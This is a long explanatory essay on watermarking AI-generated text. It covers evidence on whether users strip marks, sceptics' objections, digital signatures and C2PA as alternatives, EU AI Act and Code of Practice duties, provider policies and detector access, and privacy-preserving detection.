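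The main obstacle is that someone filtering training data usually doesn't know which model, if any, wrote a page, as *ByteMark* (2026) points out. The data may also span many years of changing models. *ByteMark* therefore proposes a common watermark that a single test could find in text from any participating model, but providers would have to adopt it.

A watermark can also reveal that someone has trained a model on another company's output. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic forbid customers to train other models on their models' text. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) shows that training on watermarked text leaves a trace in the new model, a property called radioactivity. The trace is too weak for an ordinary detector to find, so the paper develops more sensitive tests that can score millions of tokens. These tests found the trace even when only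 a small part of the training text was watermarked.

A contributor to the LessWrong thread suggests another use for the watermark, against people who split a harmful project across several accounts so that the provider never sees the whole project. If text generated by one account turns up as input to another, the watermark could help the provider link the accounts. The contributor admits that this fails if summarizing the text with a weaker model is enough to remove the watermark.

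### Defaults in other fields

Defaults have large effects elsewhere. Participation in workplace pension plans is much higher when employers enrol staff automatically and let them opt out than when they ask staff to sign up. Opting out takes little effort, but most people never do it. The same inertia could keep most watermarks in place.

The comparison fails in one important respect. A worker who stays in a pension plan usually benefits from it, but a student with a generated essay would be better off without the watermark, so he has a reason to remove it. Many users also leave the mark in only because they don't know about it, and that could change quickly. But removing a watermark can take more work than filling in an opt-out form.

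Experiments with paid online workers give a closer comparison, because these people have a motive to let AI do the job. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) had 720 people summarise medical abstracts of about 400 words, and used a classifier to estimate how many had relied on a language model. The estimate was 27.6% with no restrictions. It fell to 21.5% when the abstract was shown as an image, so that workers couldn't copy it, and to 15.9% when they were also asked not to use AI. Workers who knew that researchers were tracking the use of ChatGPT on such platforms were no less likely to use it.

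A small obstacle therefore changed some people's behaviour, but more than half of the estimated AI use remained under both measures together. The figures don't apply directly to watermarks, because the obstacle made AI harder to use, while a watermark only makes its use harder to hide. Veselovsky and colleagues warn that blocking copy and paste also deprived them of one of their best clues to who was using a model. Heavy penalties for marked text could similarly make AI use harder to trace by pushing people towards models that leave no mark.

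The willingness to hide AI use could also vary between groups of people, since the willingness to use AI seems to vary widely even among people doing similar work. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy on two platforms that pay respondents. They judged from keystrokes and pasting that under 10% of respondents on Prolific had used a language model, compared with over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

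### What would sink the argument

All three premises are empirical, and each can fail separately. If much machine text comes from models that don't mark it, most of it won't become traceable even if users make no effort to remove marks, and people can end up with unmarked text by accident. That would also weaken the argument about intent, because using such a model would show little about anyone's motives. If providers lose many customers by marking text, they will do as little of it as the law allows.

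Even if most users leave the mark in, most of those who use AI to deceive may remove it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 machine-written reviews come from real customers who wanted help with their English, and 100 are fakes from sellers. If every customer leaves the mark in and only 20 of the fakes keep it, 92% of the machine-written reviews are marked, but 80% of the fakes are not.

And even a marked fake costs its seller nothing until the shop can test for the mark.

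## The case that marking changes little

Sceptics raise four independent objections to marking text by default. They say that deceivers will escape the mark, that careless machine text was already easy to recognise, that a check that fails to find the mark can protect a cheat, and that a writing tool should do only what its user wants. Some would rather have honest writers sign their own text than have providers mark machine text.

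### Marks sort people by compliance

The legal scholar Lilian Edwards (2026) doubts that labelling rules of this kind are worth much. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, she predicts that ordinary people will accept an automatic mark, the unscrupulous will evade it, and technically skilled people who care about free speech will remove it or find a service that doesn't apply it. She compares this with the "hopeless history" of mandatory spam labelling. Those rules required senders to label advertising email as advertising, but the senders everyone wanted to filter out had the least reason to obey.

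The comparison is imperfect because a spammer had to label his own messages and could break the rule by doing nothing, whereas the provider applies a watermark, so a seller who does nothing sends out marked text. The spammer is closer to a seller who has already moved to an unmarked model. *Position* (2025) warns that a watermark can push users towards unmarked models if it serves only to catch misuse.

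The programmer James Padolsey, whom Daring Fireball quotes, thinks the mark is broad enough to implicate people who used AI harmlessly, yet fragile enough for a motivated person to remove. *The Invisible Co-signatory* (Topfer, 2026) explains that someone who wants to pass off a chatbot's answer as his own can destroy the mark by rewording heavily, while a writer who likes one of Claude's suggestions usually pastes it in unchanged, with the mark intact. The mark therefore lasts best in the text of people who aren't trying to deceive anyone.

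Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, expects these people to be harmed most. He uses AI to review and edit his articles but not to write them. He fears that people hostile to any use of AI will use a detector to accuse writers like him of cheating, because its yes-or-no result doesn't distinguish between kinds of help.

In the earlier example, 900 honest machine-written reviews and 20 of 100 fakes carried a mark. If the shop also has 4,000 honest reviews that people wrote without a machine, and the detector never errs, then 2.2% of the 920 marked reviews are fake, compared with 2.0% of the 4,080 unmarked ones. The shopper would learn almost nothing from the mark about whether to trust a review.

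If 80 of the 100 fakes kept the mark, 8.2% of marked reviews would be fake, compared with 0.5% of unmarked ones. A marked review would be about 16 times as likely to be fake as an unmarked one, though more than 90% of marked reviews would still be honest. Edwards's objection therefore depends on how many deceivers leave the mark in.

Edwards also gives the best reply to her own objection. In August 2026 a developer, Guillaume Meyer, released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark. Edwards doesn't think it defeats the law, because most people who are neither technical nor criminal don't bother with such tools. She expects the watermark to remain effective in general consumer and commercial use. Her prediction about behaviour is more convincing for people with little at stake than for a seller of fake reviews.

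### Careless machine text was already recognisable

Goedecke argues in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal* that chatbot text has always had a style that works like a watermark, so readers can do more with unmarked text than the case for marking assumes. Careful readers, like classifiers, recognise its em dashes, punchy one-liners and rhetorical contrasts, so people who paste in an answer without changing its style already give themselves away. People who avoid that style may fool most readers, but a reader suspicious enough to use Anthropic's detector could already have used Pangram. Goedecke concludes that watermarking won't catch anyone who now gets away with passing off AI text as their own.

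Gruber doubts that people would do anything with the result. In Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026), he imagines an office worker who suspects his colleagues of using AI because their messages are too long, too frequent and muddled. The worker would have to paste each message into several companies' detectors. A mark would confirm his suspicion, but he could hardly go and tell the colleague. Gruber advises readers to stop caring who or what wrote a text and to ask only whether it is good. That works for an essay read for pleasure, but it doesn't help our shopper, because a well-written review can come from someone who has never touched the grinder.

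A watermark may help people catch only a few more machine-written texts but make them much more certain about the ones they catch. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of machine-written essays and a watermark detector finds 80%, each wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and their errors are independent. A school that acts when either test is positive catches 98% of the machine-written essays, slightly more than with the classifier alone, and wrongly flags about 2% of the honest ones. A school that acts only when both are positive catches 72%, but it wrongly flags just one in 10,000 honest essays, whereas the classifier alone would flag 100. Assuming independence is reasonable for false alarms, because the watermark key's numbers are unrelated to a writer's style.

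Goedecke points out that a watermark isn't solid proof either, since a person could have chosen any of the same words. But the watermark's designer decides how rare such coincidences are.

The classifier has an advantage with text that a person wrote and a machine only polished. Mowshowitz, though he favours watermarks, agrees that Pangram is good at not flagging it. But if a student asks Claude for plain sentences without dashes, the classifier loses some of the clues it relies on, while the watermark's key still influences the choice of words. How much a watermark adds therefore depends on how many texts it catches that a classifier misses, and on whether chatbots keep a recognisable style. Both can be measured and could change with the next generation of models.

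### A failed check can become a defence

Security engineers have a rule against silent failure. The owner of a defence should be able to tell when someone has broken through it, as a homeowner usually can from a broken lock. *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models* (Gleichauf and Geer, 2024) applies this rule to text. If a student rewords an AI-generated essay until the mark is gone, nothing in the essay shows that a mark was removed.

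Gleichauf and Geer also point out that anyone with access to a detector can alter a text and test it repeatedly until it passes. Anyone who checks a mark has to rely on the company that holds the secret key, and that company might be compromised or corrupt. If the key leaks, every text already marked with it becomes doubtful. The company can change the key for future answers, but it can't re-mark the old ones.

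Edwards expects all this to cause confusion in court. Lawyers will cite removal tools to cast doubt on any mark. They will also argue that a missing mark does or doesn't show that evidence is genuine, depending on which helps their client. She adds that lower-court judges have neither the training nor the budget to resolve these disputes.

Todd Carpenter, who heads an American standards organisation, expects people to misread the results even when no lawyers are involved. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *We Can Now Track AI Generated Content* (2026), he compares AI marks with peer review. A journal can truthfully say that experts reviewed an article, but readers tend to treat that label as proof that the findings are sound, even though the review may have been careless.

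A school can catch fewer cheats with a detector than without one. Suppose teachers find 100 essays suspicious, and chatbots wrote 60 of them. Without a detector, the teachers interview all 100 students and half the cheats confess, so they catch 30. With a detector, they test the essays first, but only 20 of the 60 still carry a mark. If the teachers drop every case in which the detector finds nothing, they catch 20 cheats. If they interview the other 80 students, and half of the remaining 40 cheats confess, they catch 40 in total.

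A test that finds no watermark does harm when people take the result as proof that a person wrote the text. Providers can at least word their results to discourage this. Anthropic, for instance, states that its test can't confirm that a person wrote a text. It is unclear whether teachers and judges will respect this limit. Carpenter's pessimism is based on how people treat journal rankings and university degrees, which is relevant but isn't evidence about watermark tests.

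### A tool should serve the person using it

Gruber says he would object to the watermark even if it did no harm to the prose, because companies apply it "behind users' backs" and only they can check for it. He would find a watermark useful if anyone could test for it. A public detector would answer that complaint, but it would also let evaders keep editing and retesting a text until it passes.

Other writers object mainly to the lack of choice. In Rands in Repose's *No way to opt out*, Michael Lopp complains that the whole burden of Anthropic's decision falls on him. He is setting up checks to keep Claude's text out of his projects and is looking for another writing tool. He doesn't mind a watermark in the code Claude produces for him, because he doesn't claim to have written it.

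Topfer tells his readers how he uses AI, so he can't be accused of hiding it. He objects that someone else is now making the disclosure. His own note can explain that he drafted an essay himself and asked Claude to criticise it, but the mark gives no such context. The essay's last paragraph, which includes the line "The disclosure was mine to give," was drafted by Claude to improve on his own version. He tells readers this to show that the words could be Claude's and the idea still his.

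Topfer also complains that Anthropic marks more than it has to, because the AI Act exempts standard editing and official guidance treats faithful translation the same way. Edwards answers that the exemption lets a provider leave such text unmarked but doesn't forbid marking it. She adds that marks would be almost useless if the law allowed them only on entirely machine-written text.

Bernoff, in *Why AI text watermarks like Claude's are a great tool against slop*, says that anyone who objects to marking is really defending their own freedom to share AI text without saying so. A Reddit comment that Monash Lens quotes makes the same accusation. The accusation may be fair to some of the people who cancelled their subscriptions, but it is wrong about Topfer and about Gruber, who says he doesn't let AI write even his text messages.

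A better reply is that a text affects people other than the user. A seller who has a chatbot write fake reviews is the user, and a tool that served only him would help him deceive shoppers. Drivers can't opt out of number plates either, because the plates are there for everyone else on the road. Hargadon (2026), in *Go Ahead and Watermark*, doesn't feel that a mark takes anything from him. He compares AI to a camera that sets the exposure while the photographer decides where to point it.

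But this reply is weaker for private conversations, where there is no third person to protect. Gruber points out that Claude also marks answers that only the user will ever read. The provider does this because it can't know which answers somebody will later publish.

Carpenter also worries that hidden marks could enable surveillance if a company one day linked a text watermark to a particular customer. He says nothing indicates that Anthropic does this. He recalls Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency who went to prison for leaking a classified report. Tiny tracking dots on the page she printed helped investigators find her.

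Goedecke thinks a company that wanted to identify its users would simply store every answer. Giving each customer a separate key would work badly, because testing a text against every key would take too much computation and produce false matches. With 100 million customers and a false positive rate of one in a million per key, an unmarked text would match about 100 customers' keys.

Evidence can show whether marking makes prose worse or exposes users to surveillance, but it can't settle how much say a person should have over the text he asks for. Mowshowitz thinks marking is clearly good if the drawbacks are small, but for Topfer the loss of choice is itself the drawback. As a partial solution, *Position* suggests designing watermarks that users would want for their own purposes, such as safeguarding confidential material.

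### Signing what is genuine

In 2023 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, proposed leaving machine text unmarked and letting people vouch for their own. He argued in *Watermarking considered overrated?* that readers mostly want to know whether the named author endorses the text. For a statement from a minister's office, for example, it matters much less whether an aide or a chatbot drafted it than whether the minister stands behind it, which a digital signature can establish.

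*Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp et al., 2026) supports part of this argument for academic publishing. It concludes that even if a detector were perfect, the presence of AI-influenced text in a paper may be a poor guide to how much intellectual work the human authors did.

Filan also worried that watermarking could hinder research. Anyone who has a model's probabilities can sample text without using the watermark's key, so a company protecting its watermark would have to keep the model's parameters and probabilities from most outsiders, including researchers whose work might make AI safer. Filan said that a watermark built into the parameters would ease this worry if it worked.

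### How a signature works on a text

Suppose a columnist wants readers to be able to check that she endorses an article.

1. Her software creates a pair of matching keys. She keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one.
2. The software runs the article through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number called a digest. Changing a single comma produces a completely different digest.
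3. It uses the private key and the digest to compute a signature, which she publishes with the article.
4. A reader's software computes the digest of the text he has in front of him, then uses the public key to check whether the signature fits that digest.

RSA, an older scheme still in wide use, shows how one key can check a signature made with another. In a small example, the public key is 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the article's digest is 4. The columnist's software computes 4<sup>7</sup> = 16,384 and divides it by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The reader's software computes 16<sup>3</sup> = 4,096 and divides that by 33, which leaves 4, the same as the digest. If someone had changed the article so that its digest was 5, the two numbers wouldn't match. A forger would need the private key, and with numbers this small he could work it out by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Real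 keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and the scheme is secure only as long as nobody can factor them.

The reader must also know that the public key belongs to the columnist. Gleichauf and Geer describe the usual solution, in which an authority that people already trust signs a certificate identifying the key's owner. The reader's software checks that the certificate is still valid. If a thief steals the columnist's private key, the authority can withdraw her certificate without affecting anyone else's.

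A valid signature shows that someone with the columnist's private key vouched for these exact words. It doesn't show that she wrote them, since she could sign an article that came from Claude or another journalist. One of Filan's readers noted that signatures can track where content came from but not the tools used to create it. A signature also doesn't show that the article is true.

Signing therefore doesn't help a school. A student will willingly sign an essay that a chatbot wrote, and nobody doubts that he endorses it. Filan concedes that cheating on essays is a concern, but he doesn't think it justifies the harm to research.

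A stranger's signature wouldn't mean much to our shopper either. But if the shop certified the signing key of everyone who bought the grinder, a valid signature on a review would show that the reviewer had bought one. That is closer to what she wants to know than whether a machine chose the words. The seller could still get certificates by buying his own grinders, but he would have to make a purchase for each one.

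Signatures have one clear advantage over watermarks, because the person who carries the mark wants to keep it. A seller of fake reviews gains by removing a watermark. Removing a columnist's signature doesn't help anyone pass off a false article as hers, because an article without the signature lacks her backing. A signature therefore doesn't have to be hidden or hard to remove, and anyone can have the software that checks it.

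### Why C2PA suits files better than pasted text

C2PA uses the same kind of signature for files. The software that creates a file signs a note about its origin together with a digest of the file's contents. Unlike the columnist's personal signature, this note can name the tool that made the file, if the tool's maker cooperates. This works well for a photograph or a PDF, which people normally share as a single file with the note inside. But if someone removes the note, the copy looks the same as a file that nobody signed.

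A chatbot's answer usually isn't a file, and pasting it into the shop's form would remove any note attached to it. In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, Goedecke (2026) asks what it would mean to sign a ChatGPT answer, since there is "no artifact to pass around".

Sending the signature along with the text wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the digest covers the whole original. A paragraph quoted from the columnist's article has a different digest, and so does the complete article if a web form has turned its straight quotation marks into curly ones. Software could ignore differences in punctuation and spacing, but not a missing sentence. A watermark, by contrast, can survive in a long enough excerpt. The practical remedy for a signed text is to link every quotation to the signed original.

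A camera can sign a statement that its sensor recorded an image, but a word processor can record at most that someone typed certain words, and that person may have been copying them from a chatbot on another screen.

Antephase's *Watermark Theater* demonstrates a record, kept by the author, that gives readers much more information than a single yes or no. The author wrote the essay with Stet, a review tool that colours every passage an AI assistant wrote or altered, and 100 of the essay's 1,168 words fall within such passages. But the record exists only because the author chose to use Stet, so it can't expose people who want to hide their use of AI.

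### The cost to anonymous and unsigned writers

If signatures became common, readers might begin to distrust everything without one. Goedecke mentions that people could trust files whose C2PA notes say a human made them and distrust files without notes. Edwards worries that automated moderation will do the same on a large scale. Platforms might come to treat missing provenance data as a sign that a text is unlawful, deceptive or even untrue. According to a UK parliamentary briefing she cites from earlier in 2026, no major platform was yet filtering content by its watermarks, but she expects platforms to start.

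This would hurt people with good reasons not to sign, such as an employee who describes misconduct at work or a patient who reviews a local clinic. An anonymous writer could sign with a key that belongs to a pseudonym, which would show that the same person had signed earlier posts. But a new pseudonym has no earlier posts, and an old one links all its posts together, so a single mistake could expose the author of all of them.

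Supporters of signing can reply that a text needs a signature only when it claims to come from a particular person. Readers could go on judging anonymous letters by their contents. This works only if readers and platforms treat a missing signature as no evidence either way, and the sceptics doubt that people will treat a missing watermark that way.

Signing also takes more effort from honest people. A few providers can mark the output of hundreds of millions of users, but every writer who wants readers to believe her would need to get and use a key. The inertia that stops people from removing watermarks would also leave most genuine text unsigned, unless email programs and publishing platforms signed it automatically. A post from the columnist's own account already gives her readers much of the same assurance, at least until someone copies it elsewhere.

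## Which providers mark their text, and who can check

The arguments for and against marking assume that providers mark their text by default, which is only partly true as of early December 2026. Anthropic marks text from its Claude models worldwide, Google marks text in its Gemini app, and OpenAI has been introducing a watermark for users in the European Union. Most people who read text from these providers have no way to check whether it is marked.

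### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act applies to companies that provide AI systems for generating audio, images, video or text. In the wording Edwards quotes, they must ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The output must therefore be detectable as well as marked, but this wording leaves open who must be able to detect the mark.

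The provider's method must be effective, robust, reliable and interoperable (able to work across different companies' systems), but only "as far as this is technically feasible". The provider may also take into account cost, the limits of each kind of content and the state of the art. A watermark that disappears in translation can therefore satisfy the law if no affordable method does better. Edwards relies on this clause when she concludes that Meyer's removal tool doesn't realistically put Anthropic in breach. If researchers find an affordable watermark that survives translation, the standard could rise, and a provider that keeps using a weaker one will find that harder to justify.

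The EU AI Act doesn't require providers to mark the output of a system that only helps with standard editing, such as a spelling checker. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude's watermark can still end up in a proofread email, while a news site may publish an article written entirely by AI without labelling it. This is because the Act treats hidden marks and visible labels separately. Article 50(4) requires whoever publishes AI-generated text on a matter of public interest to label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The watermark stays in the text even when this exception removes the need for a label. Our shopper shouldn't expect a visible label on a fake review either, because a review of a coffee grinder is unlikely to count as a matter of public interest.

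The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the EU market until 2 December to comply. Most of the chatbots people used that summer fell into this group, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026). The duty has therefore applied to them for only a few days, too short a time to judge how strictly regulators will enforce it.

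The duty to mark text falls on the provider of an AI system, such as an app, not on the maker of the model inside it, which is often a different company. If a start-up sells Europeans an app that writes product descriptions with another company's model, the start-up has to make sure the text carries a mark.

### What the Code of Practice asks

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, explains how to meet these duties. Six independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, academics, governments and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary and adds no duties beyond the Act, but it makes compliance easier to demonstrate because regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. The law firm Slaughter and May says that following the Code doesn't guarantee compliance and that companies can comply in other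 ways.

The Code generally requires images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF to carry several kinds of mark, mainly signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is good enough. Plain text has nowhere to store metadata, so a watermark is the practical choice.

According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, the Code requires providers to mark text only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Our shopper's review is almost exactly that long. Many product reviews are much shorter, so a provider could leave them unmarked and still comply with the Code. Anthropic goes further and marks all text from its supported models, but a detector would have little text to analyze in a two-sentence review.

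The marks must withstand both ordinary handling and attempts to remove them. Signatories decide which attacks to prepare for, based on what is plausible for the type of content. They must also test their marking and detection before they put a system on the market, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026).

Signatories must also forbid users from removing the marks. A seller who breaks this rule could lose his account, but the rule doesn't bind someone who receives the text from him and has no contract with the provider. The AI Act places no duty on people who make removal tools. Edwards thinks Anthropic could try to use its terms of service against Meyer, but doubts it would want the bad publicity of suing him.

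Each signatory must offer a way to check content for its marks and present the result in terms ordinary people can understand. The service must usually be free, although smaller companies may charge if it is expensive to run. Slaughter and May names users and researchers among the people who should have access. Tools that look for AI content without using a mark are optional, because the Code treats them as too immature to meet the Act's standards.

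About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the time Anthropic described its watermark in August. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the signatories. Signing commits a company to the Code but doesn't show which of its products already mark their text.

### What each provider does

Anthropic has the broadest documented policy. It now lists 19 supported models, from the old Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. The watermark also appears in Claude's text when customers use it through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Users can't turn it off, though Anthropic says it will keep evaluating ways to limit it by region.

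Six of the older models on the list may not reliably mark their text when a developer changes the temperature or either of two related settings, top_p and top_k, which limit how many candidate words the model can choose from. This matters little for people using the ordinary Claude app, but a company that builds its own writing tool on one of those models could produce unmarked text, perhaps without realising it.

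Google started much earlier. The Decoder reported in 2024 that the company had built SynthID into the Gemini app and website and released its text watermarking method as open source. A newsletter writer, mvidmar, described Google in the spring of 2026 as the only company with a text watermark in regular use. It is less clear how much of the text developers get through Google's API carries the mark. Edwards finds it strange that Google's watermark caused no outcry like the one over Anthropic's.

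OpenAI has chosen a narrower default. On 5 October it announced that text from ChatGPT and from Codex, its coding assistant, would carry a watermark for eligible EU users on every plan "over the coming weeks". The watermark is off by default for customers who build products on OpenAI's models. They can switch it on anywhere in the world, but only for some models. According to Rijo, OpenAI did not name those models or say what makes a user eligible. The company said that starting in one region would give it time to learn from real use.

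On 6 November, a Japanese company's blog, TIMEWELL (2026), still described OpenAI's rollout of text marking as under way. The legal deadline for older systems has since passed, so EU users of ChatGPT should be getting marked text by now, but there is no public confirmation that all of them are.

OpenAI's default depends on the writer's location, not the reader's. A seller in Ohio who uses ChatGPT to write reviews for a German shop gets unmarked text, even though the shop's customers are in the EU. The shop's own staff might get marked text when they ask ChatGPT for an honest product description.

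The regional policy of one popular provider could have a large effect on coverage. In an invented example, ChatGPT writes 60% of the machine-written reviews on a site, Gemini 20%, Claude 10% and unmarked models the remaining 10%. If all the text from Gemini and Claude is marked, but OpenAI marks only the sixth of ChatGPT reviews that comes from EU users, coverage is 40%. It would be 90% if OpenAI marked ChatGPT's text everywhere.

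Many people use OpenAI's models through other companies' products. OpenAI lets those companies choose whether to turn on watermarking so that, it says, they can decide how it fits their own legal duties. A European writing app may have to turn it on to comply with Article 50, but an app sold only in the United States doesn't have that reason to. An app built on a current Claude model gets marked text in both places.

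Much less is known about the other large providers. Meta and Microsoft have agreed to the Code, but there is little public detail about which of their products mark text. TIMEWELL says that xAI was slower than its rivals to mark text from its chatbot, Grok. There is little public evidence that DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies put a statistical watermark in their models' text.

### California and China

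California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to embed information about origin in images, video and audio and to offer a free public tool for checking them. CEPA, a think tank, states that the Act leaves out text, and *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the duty to offer a tool in the same way. Edwards describes the Act as a very similar law that also covers text, but this appears to be a mistake. Aaronson's earlier disappointment with California was about the exclusion of text. If an American gets marked text from Claude, the reason is therefore Anthropic's worldwide policy, not California's law.

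China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, cover text. They require a visible label, such as a line stating that AI generated the text, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. In CEPA's view, they go further than the American rules. But neither label is part of the wording, so a seller who copies a review out of a chatbot loses the metadata and can leave out the visible line. The labels mainly help people who see the text where it originally appeared.

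### Who may use a detector

Anthropic's text detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement agencies, media organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can ask for access. Businesses can also use it to check their own Claude output if the Act obliges them to. A shop that wants to test its customers' reviews doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. Anthropic says it plans to widen access over time.

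OpenAI accepts applications for access to its detector from researchers and expert organisations, and decides each one individually. An ordinary school might therefore get access to Anthropic's detector but not OpenAI's. Its teachers then couldn't check essays for ChatGPT's mark, even if most of their students use ChatGPT.

Google runs a portal where people can upload content to check. When it introduced the portal in 2025, Google gave early testers access and invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waiting list. It is unclear how widely Google has since opened the portal for checking text.

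Files are much easier to check. Anthropic has a free public tool for reading the signed notes it attaches to files, and OpenAI offers public tools for images and audio.

Ball calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency" because only software can read the mark. On 2 December, the day the transition period ended, Byrne reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (2026) that Aaronson was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

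Regulators will have to decide whether restricted access satisfies European law. Anthropic presents its list of eligible organisations as consistent with its commitments under the Code. But Slaughter and May's summary suggests that users should be able to check content too. If so, it is hard to justify permanently denying most of them access to the detector.

### Why a public detector is risky

Like Gleichauf and Geer, the digital rights group EFF warns that a public detector lets evaders edit and retest a text until it passes. Without access to one, a student who rewords a chatbot's essay has to guess when he has changed enough. He may stop too early, or spend as long rewording the essay as he would have spent writing it.

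A public detector therefore makes the student more likely to get caught if he leaves the mark in, because more teachers can test his essay. But he may be better off if he edits the mark out, because he can stop as soon as the test comes back clean. If that cuts the work from ten minutes to five, evasion becomes worthwhile at a one in 120 chance of getting caught instead of one in 60.

People could also use a detector to learn how the watermark works. In Scientific American's *Tech Companies’ New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn’t Enough*, the computer scientist Florian Kerschbaum says that detectors need enough protection to prevent reverse-engineering but must still be accessible enough for people to use.

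OpenAI gives a different reason for keeping its detector off the public web, which is that it could miss watermarks or return false positives. The concern here is that honest users would misread a result. Clearer wording and a stricter threshold would reduce that risk, but they would not stop an evader from testing his edits.

A provider can make evasion harder by limiting how many tests each account can run, which the Code encourages. Ten a day would be plenty for our shopper but would seriously hinder a seller trying to remove the mark from 10,000 reviews, unless he opened many accounts. The limit would hardly hinder a student trying to do the same with one essay. The shop would need a much higher limit to screen all its reviews, so it would need separate approval from the provider.

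Providers could combine these arrangements by offering a slow public tool that returns only "found" or "not found" and a faster service for approved organisations. The public tool would still help some evaders. How much this matters depends on how many would give up without it, since someone who rewords a text thoroughly enough can evade detection without checking the result.

### One key for each provider

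Even a public detector would test for only one provider's mark. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that run the same open model, each marking its output with its own key. A reader checking a suspicious post would have to consult a hundred detectors.

Software could send the text to all hundred detectors at once, but the false alarms would add up. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, and their errors are independent, about 63% of unmarked texts (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) would get at least one false alarm. To bring this down to about 1%, each detector would need a false positive rate of one in 10,000, and would then miss more of the marks in short reviews.

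Kerschbaum and *ByteMark* both favor a single watermarking protocol for all widely used generators, although Kerschbaum expects that getting every company to cooperate will be hard. If all the providers used the same secret key, a leak at any one of them would let outsiders forge or remove everyone's mark. A shared public service that passes each text to separate detectors would avoid this, but every provider would have to keep its own detector running and agree on the terms of access.

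The Code introduces its interoperability requirements in stages because, apart from signed metadata, common technical standards don't exist yet. For now, a company can comply with the Code by using a watermark that only its own detector recognises.

### Checking a text without revealing it

Most detectors also require the person checking to send the text to whoever runs the detector and trust the answer. A hospital that wants to know whether its staff wrote confidential reports with a chatbot may not be allowed to send those reports to the chatbot's provider. The provider might have a reason to deny that its model wrote something harmful.

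Some researchers have designed watermarks with two keys, a secret one for marking text and a public one for testing it, so anyone can run the test on their own computer. Luan and colleagues say that these designs often need hundreds of tokens, which limits their use on short texts. The public key also lets people trying to evade detection test their text as many times as they like.

Luan and colleagues' own system, VOW, keeps the key secret but lets the provider apply it to a text that the provider can't read. It uses a version of the red-green lists. The hospital could test a report in five steps:

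1. Before marking any text, the provider publishes a signed record that commits it to a particular key and a particular test.
2. The hospital's software divides the report into short overlapping sequences of tokens and drops any repeats.
3. It disguises each sequence with a random number and sends the disguised versions to the provider.
4. The provider applies its secret key to them and returns the results, with a proof that it used the key in the public record.
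5. The software removes the disguise and counts the green sequences.

A toy example shows how the disguise works. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23. The hospital's software turns a sequence into the number 4 and picks 5 as its random number. It computes 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 and sends the provider the remainder, 12. The provider's secret key is 3, so the provider computes 12<sup>3</sup> = 1,728 and sends back the remainder, 3.

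The software now undoes the fifth power it applied earlier by raising the provider's answer, 3, to the ninth power. This works because powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps in this system, and 5 × 9 is one more than a multiple of 11. The result is 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683, which leaves 18. Applying the provider's key directly to the original 4 would give the same answer, because 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 also leaves 18. But the provider saw only the 12, which could have come from another sequence combined with a different random number. The software then turns the 18 into a number between 0 and 1, and the sequence is green if that number is below a fixed cut-off. Real systems use numbers so large that the hospital can't work out the key from the provider's answers.

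If half of all possible sequences are green, an unmarked text with 200 sequences should contain about 100 green ones, and fewer than one such text in 100,000 would contain 131 or more. Luan and colleagues set the false positive rate at one in 100,000. They found the mark in 99.4% of marked texts of 200 tokens and wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked texts. These results are much better than those OpenAI reports at the same length, but red-green lists are easier to detect partly because they change the model's word probabilities.

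The provider learns only how many sequences the hospital tested. It can refuse to answer, but it can't pass off a wrong answer as correct. The hospital can later show its record to a court, which can check the result without the secret key. This doesn't show that the provider marks everything it promised to mark.

This privacy makes a public detector riskier, because a provider that can't read the texts won't notice somebody testing version after version of the same essay. VOW also shows users which sequences are green, and a forger can use this to choose words that pass the test. Without knowing the key, Luan and colleagues built texts this way that passed all three red-green detectors they tried. They designed VOW for organisations that examine their own records, which have less reason to fool the detector than a student or a seller.

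### Marks that could identify a user

Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the chat. OpenAI's detector doesn't identify users either. But a provider could build a watermark that identifies users, by encoding an account number in the pattern or by giving each account its own key and checking which key matches a text.

Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026), in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, tested twelve watermarking methods, nine of them for text, by giving each of up to 16 simulated users a separate key. Every user's model answered the same prompts, so that the subject matter couldn't reveal the user. Someone holding all the keys could trace at least 96% of the outputs to the right user with every method, at a false positive rate of 1% for each key.

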